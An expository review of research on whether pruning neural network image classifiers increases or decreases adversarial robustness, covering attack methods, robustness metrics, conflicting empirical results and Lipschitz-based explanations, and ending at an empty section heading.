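# Why pruning can increase adversarial robustness, and when a robustness-aware choice of what to prune increases it further

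## Adversarial examples, pruning and how robustness is measured

Pruning is the removal of weights, filters or whole layers from a trained neural network, usually to reduce the storage and computation it needs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses much the same definition, with the example of a picture of a panda and a near-identical copy to which the network gives another name. Adversarial examples are a practical concern for pruned networks because phones, cameras and other inexpensive devices often run them, and an attacker can buy such a device and study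 it.

In some experiments, networks trained on clean data have resisted attacks slightly better after pruning. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) saw such gains in robustness after mild pruning and remarked that they contradict the general assumption that capacity helps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity than a merely accurate one, which suggests that pruning should make a network easier to attack. Their reasoning was that a robust network has to separate a small region around every data point, rather than just the points themselves, and this can take a much more complicated boundary between the classes. They also observed that enlarging a network trained only on clean data made it more robust to simple one-step attacks.

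That assumption is disputed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that larger networks appear more robust against attacks that follow the gradient, but that a stronger optimisation-based attack removes the advantage. Whether there is a puzzle, and how large it is, therefore depends on the attack used and how robustness is defined.

### Perturbations, budgets and margins

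Write $x$ for an input, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x+\delta$ for what the model receives. For images, three norms are in common use for the size of $\delta$, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $(\sum_i \delta_i^2)^{1/2}$.
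- $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed, however large each change is.

In a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.03 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.03, an $L_2$ size of 0.96 and an $L_0$ size of 1,024. Changing one pixel by 0.96 gives the same $L_2$ size, but an $L_\infty$ size of 0.96 and an $L_0$ size of 1. A model may tolerate one of these changes and fail on the other, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated norm.

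It also has to specify a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the maximum size of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker may use. Mądry and colleagues use a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The second figure is for pixel values from 0 to 255, and is only about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Budgets in different norms have no common scale, and none of the norms perfectly measures what people notice.

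A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin of an input is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $Z_i$ the score of class $i$. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and for a correctly classified input the attacker's task is to get across it, which means bringing the margin down to zero. How far the attacker must go depends also on the sensitivity, that is, on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A local Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on it: if the constant is $K$ in some neighbourhood of $x$, then moving the input by a distance $d$ within that neighbourhood changes the scores by at most $Kd$. A large margin and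 a low sensitivity both keep adversarial examples at a distance, and a simple inequality joins the two.

### The attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the quickest of the standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error, $L$) with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

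$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is a single step, and Carlini and Wagner point out that its design aims at speed and does not try to find the smallest perturbation that works.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually starting from a random point within the budget. After each step, it moves the input back into the permitted region if it has left, then recomputes the gradient. PGD can therefore follow a curved loss surface and find adversarial examples that FGSM misses because it extrapolates along a straight line.

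FGSM and PGD both take the budget as given and try to do as much damage as possible within it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool treats the network as if flat planes separated its classes, steps towards the nearest plane, and repeats the calculation from the new position until the class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises

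$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the second term is positive while any other class outscores $t$ and zero once $t$ leads. The attack searches for the smallest constant $c$ at which it still succeeds, so that the optimisation gives as much weight as possible to keeping $\delta$ small. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can run the attack for each one and keep the result closest to the original input.

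AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. An input counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, call AutoAttack the reference method because a single attack with default settings is often unreliable.

In all of these tests, a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none within the budget. The search may have missed one, for instance because of gradient masking, where the gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. Weak attacks give loose bounds, so an improvement under FGSM alone is weak evidence of greater robustness.

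### Training and pruning

A standard-trained model is trained only on clean data. In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD perturbs each batch of inputs to raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Bai, Luo and Zhao (2020), in *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, called this the most effective way to gain robustness in practice. But it takes a lot of compute and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. Even a small robustness gain from pruning a standard-trained model would therefore be useful, because it would be a by-product of making the network smaller.

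Pruning multiplies each weight by 0 or 1. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) write the pruned network as $f(x; M \odot W')$, where $M$ is the mask of zeros and ones and $W'$ is the set of weights. These may differ from the original weights $W$ because training can continue after pruning. They survey 81 papers and sort pruning methods by four choices.

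**What to remove.** Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The weight matrices keep their original size, so ordinary hardware does not run the network much faster. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, convolutional filters or layers, so the network has fewer or smaller matrices.

Ordinary pruning criteria do not take attacks into account. The most common one removes the weights with the smallest absolute values; others use gradients, and random removal serves as a baseline. A robustness-aware criterion scores weights or units by their effect on the model's behaviour under perturbation or attack. Either kind can rank candidates within each layer (locally) or across the whole network (globally), and this choice can greatly change which layers are pruned most.

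One-shot pruning cuts the network to its target size in one step. Iterative pruning alternates between pruning and training. Merkle and colleagues, for example, train the network until it stops improving, remove half of what is left, and repeat.

**With or without fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning is further training after pruning. It usually starts from the surviving weights' current values, though some methods first reset them to earlier or new random values. Fine-tuning changes the weights that pruning kept, so if a network is more robust after both steps, the extra training may account for some of the gain. A fair control would give the unpruned network the same extra training.

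The amount removed appears in the literature both as sparsity, the share of weights or units that have gone, and as a compression rate, the original size divided by the new one. A compression rate $r$ corresponds to a sparsity of $1 - 1/r$:

| Compression rate | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 98.4% |

Raising the compression ratio from 32 to 64 removes under 2% of the original weights, but half of those that remained. Papers also use the term differently. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that when a network keeps a tenth of its weights, some authors report a compression ratio of 10 and others report 10%. Blalock and colleagues found the same problem with columns headed "Pruned%", which sometimes gave the share of weights removed and sometimes the share remaining.

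They also found that comparisons between pruning methods are unreliable even for ordinary accuracy. The apparent ranking of two methods could reverse depending on the learning rate used to train the original network, and differences in fine-tuning caused nearly as much variation as differences in the pruning method. An experiment meant to detect a change in robustness of a percentage point or two should start every method from the same trained network and repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds.

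### Two measures that can disagree

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Robustness can also be measured as the average distance from each input to the nearest adversarial example that the attack finds. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) argues for the average $L_2$ distance because a model can become more robust without becoming more accurate under a particular attack.

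Both are reasonable, and they can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that for four test images the nearest adversarial examples of model A lie at distances 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8, while those of model B all lie at 0.6. The average distance is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, so A looks more robust. At a budget of 0.5, however, A keeps one image in four and B keeps all of them. Raise the budget to 1.0 and the order flips again: A still has its one image and B has none. (These numbers are invented, but nothing about them is exotic. One image that is very hard to attack is enough to lift an average.)

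A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, makes such cases visible. If inputs that the model already gets wrong count as distance zero, the average distance is the area under this curve, so when two models' curves cross, each can score better on some measure. A smallest-perturbation attack yields the whole curve from a single run, whereas PGD or AutoAttack needs a separate run for every budget, which is one reason many papers report a single point. When an attack does not always succeed, Carlini and Wagner average the distance over the successes only. This excludes the inputs that were hardest to attack, so a model can appear less robust because some attacks on it failed.

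Robustness comparisons should also track clean accuracy, because mild pruning sometimes raises it, and a model that classifies more clean inputs correctly has more inputs that it could still classify correctly under attack. If robust accuracy and clean accuracy both rise by one point, the model may only have become a slightly better classifier.

### Three situations to compare

Everything that follows turns on whose adversarial examples the pruned model faces. An experimenter can measure:

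1. the unpruned model under an attack computed against itself, which is the baseline;
2. the pruned model under a transferred attack, usually one computed against the unpruned original;
3. the pruned model under a fresh attack, computed against the pruned model itself.

In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) distinguished transferred from fresh attacks on compressed networks and tied each to a practical case. A firm may prune a public model and build it into a product. An attacker who has only the public model must rely on transfer, while one who buys the product and extracts the network can attack it directly. They also studied attacks transferred from the pruned model to the hidden original, which test the safety of the original rather than any benefit from pruning.

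Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could also mislead another network trained on different data. Such transfer is imperfect, so a pruned model can seem more robust than it is when tested on examples made for the unpruned model. DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes, so its examples lie only just across the boundary of the model it attacked. Pruning shifts that boundary a little, and some of the old examples then fall on the correct side, even if the new boundary is just as close to the original image in another direction. Suppose the unpruned model classifies 30% of images correctly under attack, and the pruned model classifies 50% correctly under the transferred attack but 30% under a fresh one. The 20-point gain would protect against an attacker who has only the old model, but not against one who has the new model. Setting Carlini and Wagner's parameter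 $\kappa$ above zero narrows the gap between the two attacks by pushing examples deeper into the wrong class, where they transfer more readily.

Only the fresh attack, compared with the baseline at the same budget, measures robustness to an informed attacker. Merkle and colleagues meet this standard by computing every adversarial example on the exact model under test, pruned or not. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) ran both transferred and fresh attacks on compressed models, using universal perturbations, which are single patterns that mislead a model on many different inputs. Other experiments differ in which of these tests they run, and in norm, budget and fine-tuning. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) observes that published results on compression and robustness contradict one another. At least some of these contradictions could arise just because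 transferred and fresh attacks measure different things.

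## What happens to robustness when ordinary pruning is applied

Much of the contradiction between published results arises because experimenters pruned different amounts of the network. Networks trained on clean data often become slightly more robust under mild pruning, then much less robust under heavy pruning. The drop is easy to measure, but the gain is usually a few percentage points, so chance, extra training or better clean accuracy could account for some of it.

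### The rise and the fall

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, measured how robustness changed as they pruned four architectures more and more heavily. For MNIST they used two small networks, LeNet-300-100, which has two hidden fully connected layers, and LeNet-5, which is convolutional. For CIFAR-10 they used two deeper networks, one similar to the VGG family and ResNet-32, whose shortcut connections let signals skip layers. They trained ten copies of each network. In each round of pruning, they removed the smallest third of the remaining weights by absolute value and then retrained the network. This removed 56% of the weights after two rounds, 91% after six and nearly 99% after eleven.

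They attacked each pruned network directly. They measured robust accuracy under FGSM and a randomised version of it, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. They also used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack to measure the average $L_2$ distance to an adversarial example, counting misclassified images as zero. On all four architectures, both measures rose with pruning up to some threshold and then dropped. The $L_2$ distance in particular could drop sharply while clean accuracy was still intact. Developers commonly prune until clean accuracy starts to suffer, and by then a network may already have lost robustness.

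When Guo and colleagues pruned a linear model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, its accuracy under FGSM improved, but its average DeepFool distance fell slightly in the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001. The $L_2$ gain therefore seems to need a nonlinear network, and their theorems offer a reason why.

To see what happens at the far end of the curve, they took two heavily compressed LeNets from the internet, together with the dense originals:

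| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 0.789 | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 0.679 | 1.74 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 0.266 | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 0.382 | 1.11 |

LeNet-5 became less robust to both attacks. LeNet-300-100 became less robust to one but gained nearly 12 points under FGSM, so even at 98% sparsity, the effect of pruning on robustness can depend on the attack.

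Robustness also rose and then fell in a related experiment that removed no weights. Guo and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed more neurons to output exactly zero. Under FGSM, LeNet-300-100 classified 28.6% of images correctly without the penalty, 39.9% when 76% of the relevant neurons output zero, and 21.0% when 95% did. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.3%.

Merkle and colleagues objected that one budget and one pruning method could not support a general claim, and they ran a much larger grid in 2021. Their nine pruning methods combined three kinds of target (single weights, convolution kernels and whole filters) with three ways of choosing: smallest magnitude within each layer, smallest magnitude across the network, and at random. They used three fresh attacks, one for each norm: PGD for $L_\infty$, Carlini-Wagner for $L_2$, and for $L_0$ the Brendel-Bethge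 attack, which starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. The main results come from ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from the ImageNet photographs. This table gives accuracies in per cent when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network, at the lower and higher ends of the budgets they tried:

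| Test | Unpruned | Compression 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57 | 86.21 | 86.58 | 86.82 | 86.01 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.125/255 | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.23 | 74.61 | 72.19 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 25.78 | 15.78 |
| $L_2$, budget 10 | 61.88 | 60.94 | 62.42 | 61.33 | 51.48 |
| $L_2$, budget 25 | 21.64 | 24.30 | 18.75 | 14.69 | 9.22 |
| $L_0$, 20 pixels | 68.05 | 70.62 | 69.30 | 66.56 | 62.11 |
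| $L_0$, 170 pixels | 27.66 | 31.02 | 26.44 | 18.28 | 10.23 |

Pruning half of the weights raised robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 34.77% to 37.73%, but pruning to compression 16 lowered it to 15.78%, a loss more than six times as large as the gain. (Merkle and colleagues report the gain as 2.50 points, but their own accuracies differ by 2.96.) Clean accuracy does not reveal this loss. It was highest at compression 8, where robust accuracy under this attack had already fallen by nine points.

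The rise is also less consistent than the fall. At compression 2, robustness rose in nine of the twelve combinations of attack and budget and fell in the other three, all under the $L_2$ attack. At compression 16, it fell in all twelve. Merkle and colleagues report similar behaviour for the three other architectures they tested.

In their $L_2$ results, some pruning method always beat the unpruned network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, even at high compression. The filter methods did best, and for heavier pruning the best choice was to remove filters at random, which they called intriguing and left for further research. Part of the advantage over magnitude pruning probably comes from ordinary accuracy. At compression 32, the networks with randomly removed filters still classified 75.44% of clean images correctly, compared with 50.76% for those that had lost their smallest filters across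 the whole network. That can't explain why the random method beat the unpruned network, though. The claim that some method always helps also calls for caution, because the best of nine methods will often beat a baseline by luck, and a developer would have to know in advance which one to pick.

### The opposite finding

In the same year as Guo and colleagues, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, reported that pruning makes networks more vulnerable. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for ten epochs (passes through the training data), pruned it in one step and trained it for ten more. Like Guo and colleagues they removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, and in a second version the filters with the smallest average weights. Clean accuracy hardly moved, but accuracy under FGSM fell steeply:

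| Removed | Clean | FGSM, budget 0.1 | FGSM, 0.2 | FGSM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 70.3% | 30.4% | 13.6% |
| 98% of weights | 99.0% | 47.1% | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 75% of filters | 98.8% | 52.8% | 16.5% | 8.5% |

PGD at a budget of 0.3 fooled all three networks almost every time, so its results can't be used to rank their robustness. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the model's predictions. Under this attack, the weight-pruned network was about as accurate as the unpruned one (59.2% against 59.6%), but the filter-pruned network was less accurate (52.6%).

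A second set of experiments used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Removing 94% of the weights lowered its accuracy at the smallest FGSM budget from 66.1% to 54.9%, and removing 60% of the filters lowered it to 49.9%.

Guo and colleagues noted that this work and another workshop paper had reached opposite conclusions, but didn't try to explain why. In NeurIPS's published reviews of their paper, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), one referee leans towards rejection, writes that the unexplained conflict raises doubts about the correctness of the results, and is also confused by the sudden drop in robustness beyond a threshold.

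That drop is probably most of the explanation. Wang and colleagues chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, so on standard-trained models they measured only the high-compression end of the curve. Removing 98% of the weights is a compression rate of 50, and removing 94% is a rate of about 17, where Merkle and colleagues also found large losses. Their filter pruning is more severe than it looks, because when a convolutional layer loses three quarters of its filters, the next layer loses three quarters of its input channels. If every layer is cut equally, removing 75% of the filters removes about 94% of the weights in an inner layer.

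Wang and colleagues found some evidence that pruning can increase robustness, although not in a standard-trained model. After they trained the wide residual network on PGD examples, removing less than half of it made it slightly more accurate and robust.

The amount removed does not fully determine the effect on robustness, however. At the same FGSM budget of 0.1 on MNIST, LeNet-300-100 gained 12 points at 98% sparsity, LeNet-5 lost 11 at 99%, and the network of Wang and colleagues lost 23 at 98%. The three networks differ in architecture, pruning procedure, and training before and after pruning. Pruning Wang and colleagues' network a third of the weights at a time would show whether it also improves at first, but neither paper reports this test.

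### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, made the strongest claim in favour of pruning: they proposed it as a defence. Their usual criterion for ranking filters and layers, based on a statistical technique called partial least squares, takes no account of attacks. They removed the lowest-ranked ones in one step and fine-tuned the network on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. Then they ran fresh FGSM attacks at 8/255. The changes, in percentage points, were:

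| Network | Removed | Under FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +1.05 | +0.17 |
| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +0.89 |

The pruning was mild (10% of the filters in ResNet56), so the gains are consistent with the early part of the curve. The VGG16 results fit less well. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that deeper networks benefit more from pruning because they have more surplus capacity. The order of the three averages agrees with this explanation, but the evidence comes from only three architectures.

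Pruning raised ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM from 21.60% to 25.28%, so it still got about three quarters of the images wrong under an attack that takes only one step. At such a budget, a standard-trained network usually classifies almost no images correctly under PGD. The wide residual network of Wang and colleagues got 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images right before pruning and none after. Merkle and colleagues could measure a gain under PGD because they used budgets at least eight times smaller. ResNet56 did gain 3.68 points of FGSM accuracy, but this doesn't show that it would resist a competent attacker with the same budget any better than before.

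Jordao and Pedrini averaged FGSM results with those from two tests of tolerance to common damage. One test alters images with blur, contrast changes and similar transformations, and the other covers the centre with a black square. Neither is optimised to find the change that would hurt the model most. When they removed both filters and layers from ResNet56, accuracy rose by 4.62 points with the square but fell by 4.13 with the transformations. They also compared pruning with competing defences on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with this kind of ordinary damage. Pruning did fairly well, but that result has little bearing on adversarial examples.

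Five ordinary criteria for choosing which filters to prune, including the sum of absolute weights, gave FGSM robustness gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points on ResNet56. This is some evidence that the gain does not depend on picking a particular criterion. But each gain is measured against an unpruned ResNet56. If the same unpruned network was used every time and it was unusually weak against FGSM, all five gains would be too large by the same amount.

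The same paper's results show that a transferred attack can exaggerate the gain from pruning. FGSM examples computed on the unpruned ResNet56 left the pruned version with 32.73% accuracy. That is 11 points above the baseline, three times the gain when the attack is computed on the pruned network itself. When Jordao and Pedrini tested the unpruned network on examples computed on the pruned one, it scored 33.91%. Each network does better on the other's adversarial examples than on its own, so most of the 11 points come from the mismatch between attack and target. Jordao and Pedrini instead interpret the result as further support for the robustness of pruned networks.

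Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, removed between 10% and 50% of the filters from four standard-trained architectures. They tested each pruned model only with transferred attacks, using adversarial examples that seven attacks had produced on the unpruned model. Robustness stayed about the same. When filters were chosen by their $L_2$ norm, for example, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 went from 7.1% to between 6.7% and 7.1% for DenseNet121, and from 7.4% to between 4.1% and 6.7% for MobileNet. A few results show large jumps. With another criterion, MobileNet's accuracy under PGD reached 18.3% at 10% pruning, but it was back at 4.6% by 20%, and the $L_2$ criterion gave no such jump at 10%. Such an isolated gain is hard to attribute to pruning in general.

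A transferred attack is usually easier to resist than one generated against the model itself, so it should favour the pruned models. They still mostly gained no robustness, which counts against a general rule that mild filter pruning makes a network more robust.

### Pruning or retraining

In nearly all of these experiments, the pruned network received extra training and the unpruned one did not. Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned network for 200 more epochs. Vora and colleagues found that clean accuracy improved by as much as five points for some models, and they attribute part of the improvement to fine-tuning.

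Jordao and Pedrini ran two experiments that help to separate the causes. In one, they removed a single filter from a trained network, measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, then put the filter back and repeated the test with the next one. For 80.36% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point. For 8.04%, it raised accuracy under FGSM with no loss of clean accuracy. Removing a layer helped much less often. It never improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, and it improved robustness with a loss of up to one point for fewer than a fifth of the layers.

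So retraining is not necessary for an improvement. The experiment counts improvements of any size, though, and removing one filter among many may change the outcome for only a few test images. If such removals had no systematic effect, about half of them might still improve accuracy slightly by chance. Eighty per cent is well above half, but the filters all belong to one network and are tested on the same images, so their results are not independent, and a quirk of that network or those images could shift many of them in the same direction. The finding supports a direct effect of removal on FGSM accuracy but does not show how large it is.

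The other experiment varied what happened after pruning. Instead of fine-tuning the surviving weights of ResNet56, Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned architecture from scratch:

| Training after pruning | Change under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the surviving weights | +3.68 |
| From new random weights, one training length | +3.64 |
| From new random weights, another training length | +1.64 |
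| From the original network's early weights | +1.40 |

With the better of the two training lengths, a slightly smaller network trained from scratch did as well as the pruned and fine-tuned one. If the gain is real, much of it may come from having fewer filters, and it may not be essential to remove them from an already trained network. That would fit the idea that pruning acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. But changing only the length of training changed the gain by two points, which is more than the whole gain for MobileNetV2.

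### Gains and run-to-run noise

Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure differ in robustness just because they started from different random weights. Most of the gains above are small enough for this variation to matter.

Guo and colleagues' ten unpruned LeNet-5 networks averaged 99.11% clean accuracy, with a spread of 0.04 points, and 73.9% accuracy under FGSM, with a spread of 1.9 points. For LeNet-300-100, the spreads were 0.07 points for clean accuracy and 1.1 points under FGSM. Robust accuracy therefore varied 15 to 50 times as much as clean accuracy. An unpruned LeNet-5 that they downloaded scored 78.9% under the same attack, five points above the average of their own networks. How a network is trained can evidently affect its robustness more than mild pruning does.

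Against that spread, the 11-point drop in the over-pruned LeNet-5 is large, and so is the 11-point rise that Guo and colleagues got by silencing neurons in LeNet-300-100. Jordao and Pedrini's gain of 3.68 points is harder to judge because they report single figures without a spread. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, chance in the choice of images contributes only about half a point, but we don't know how much ResNet56 would vary from one training run to the next. If it varied as much as LeNet-5, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and a gap of 3.68 would not be unusual. The 0.64-point gain for MobileNetV2 is too small to mean anything on its own.

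Merkle and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, but they attacked the ResNet18 networks with only 256 images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 34.77% to 37.73%, or from 445 to 483 correct classifications out of 1,280 across the five runs. That is about eight more images per network. For a single network near 35% accuracy, the standard error with 256 images is 3 points, as large as the gain. Using the same images before and after pruning cancels part of this error, but how much depends on how many images changed in each direction. If, say, pruning fixed 28 misclassifications and introduced 20 new ones, the net gain of eight would have a standard error of about seven.

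Their data also include a check on training noise, probably unintended. They trained a new set of unpruned networks for each of the nine pruning methods. At compression 1 nothing has been pruned, so these nine sets are nominally identical. Yet their average clean accuracies, each taken over five runs, range from 84.43% to 86.31%. That 1.9-point gap is larger than the 0.64-point gain in clean accuracy at compression 2 in the table above. If robust accuracy varies more than clean accuracy here too, as it did in the LeNets, a difference of three points between two sets of runs would not be surprising.

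This comparison is somewhat too harsh on Merkle and colleagues. Each pruned network is derived from the unpruned network used as its baseline, so the two share their starting weights and initial training, and the difference between them should be less noisy than the difference between unrelated networks. The improvement in nine of the twelve attack settings is also some evidence that pruning helped, but it is much weaker than nine successes in twelve independent trials. The settings share the same networks and images, and a set of networks that resists PGD unusually well at 0.5/255 will tend to do so at 1/255 too.

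The losses at compression 8 and 16 are much larger than any of this noise. For mild pruning, the evidence supports a small gain on some networks, though its size is uncertain, and the true effect in the ResNet18 experiment could plausibly be zero.

### How much of the gain follows clean accuracy

Better clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by at most the same amount. If clean accuracy rises by half a point, the newly correct images add half a point to robust accuracy only if the model still classifies all of them correctly under attack.

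To estimate how much of the robustness gain in Merkle and colleagues' ResNet18 comes from better clean accuracy, we can divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy. This gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. At the smallest PGD budget, 0.125/255, the share is 87% both before pruning and at compression 2, so better clean accuracy is enough to explain the 0.39-point gain in robust accuracy. At 1/255 the share rises from 41% to 44%, and clean accuracy explains little of the gain of almost three points.

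Higher clean accuracy also can't account for all of Jordao and Pedrini's gain on ResNet56, where accuracy rose by 3.68 points under FGSM but only 0.60 on clean images. On MobileNetV2 with filters removed, the gains were 0.64 and 0.37, so clean accuracy could account for more than half. They also pruned repeatedly and compared clean accuracy with accuracy under attack across the resulting networks. The highest correlation they found was 0.31. On VGG16, clean accuracy rose while accuracy under FGSM fell.

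Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness. It doesn't explain the larger robustness gains, and it stays high well past the pruning level at which robustness starts to collapse.

### Work since 2025

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still describes the findings on pruning and robustness as contradictory. It contrasts a study in which heavy magnitude pruning reduced robustness with one in which structured pruning of standard-trained networks improved it. The two studies differ in both the kind and the amount of pruning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Structured pruning alone does not guarantee a gain, since Wang and colleagues found large losses when they removed whole filters.

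Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, report more direct evidence against a benefit from structured pruning. They studied networks whose weights are concentrated in a few neurons or directions, which makes the rest easy to remove. Across several datasets and architectures, including modern ones, these compressible networks were easier to attack, even after adversarial training. However, the networks were compressible before any pruning, so the experiments do not directly measure the effect of removing a tenth of an ordinary network's filters. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity reduced it, the same pattern as in 2018.

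By contrast, *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports that its pruned networks resist adversarial perturbations better than dense ones, although its pruning criterion does not take attacks into account. The method compares how training on data from several sources, such as different styles of picture, would change each weight. It favours weights that would change in the same direction for all sources and first removes those that would change in opposite directions. But it learns which weights to keep over many training steps, so the result is not a test of simple magnitude pruning, and a gain could come from discarding features that work only for one source.

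None of these three works repeats the basic experiment: a standard-trained network, mild magnitude pruning, fresh attacks stronger than FGSM, several seeds, thousands of test images, and an unpruned control with equal extra training. Merkle and colleagues' 2021 grid comes closest, but it lacks that control and doesn't test its main network on thousands of images.

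## Why removing weights can make a network less sensitive to perturbations

Pruning can change both the margin of an input and the sensitivity of the network. If it lowers the sensitivity by a larger proportion than the margin, the network should tolerate larger perturbations. Several papers explain the small gains in robustness after mild pruning this way.

### The guaranteed radius

Suppose a network correctly assigns an input $x$ to class $y$. Let $K_i$ be a local Lipschitz constant for $Z_y - Z_i$, the lead of class $y$ over a rival class $i$, valid within a distance $R$ of $x$. A perturbation of size $d$ can then reduce this lead by at most $K_i d$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

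$$\|\delta\| < \min\left\{\min_{i \neq y} \frac{Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)}{K_i},\; R\right\}.$$

Guo and colleagues took this guarantee from earlier work and based their theory of pruning on it. If one constant $K$ covers all the rival classes, the first term is the margin divided by $K$. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) instead use a constant $L$ for the whole list of scores. For $L_2$ perturbations, they divide the margin by $\sqrt{2}L$ because the correct score can fall while a rival's score rises. They also point out that such a guarantee only ensures that the prediction stays the same within the radius, even if it is confidently wrong.

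$K$ depends on which norm bounds the perturbation. With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, an attacker can move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction. If the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, this lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so $K$ is the $L_1$ norm of the weights. For an $L_2$ budget, $K$ is their $L_2$ norm. In a nonlinear network, the gradient of the margin with respect to the input replaces the weights, and $K$ is the largest norm of that gradient in the neighbourhood.

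Attacks give an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the guaranteed radius is a lower bound. These bounds are equal for a linear model with two classes, but they can be far apart for a deep network. Exact Lipschitz constants are too hard to compute for networks of useful size, so researchers usually multiply the constants of each layer. Brau and colleagues call the result overly pessimistic.

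This product can be much larger than the network's true sensitivity. In a small invented network, the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first signal by 0.1 and the second by 10. Together they leave both signals unchanged, so the true sensitivity is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 100. Pruning the two weights of 0.1 makes the output zero for every input, so the network no longer works, yet the product is still 100. Bounds of this kind can also improve when the decision boundary has hardly moved.

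### A linear example

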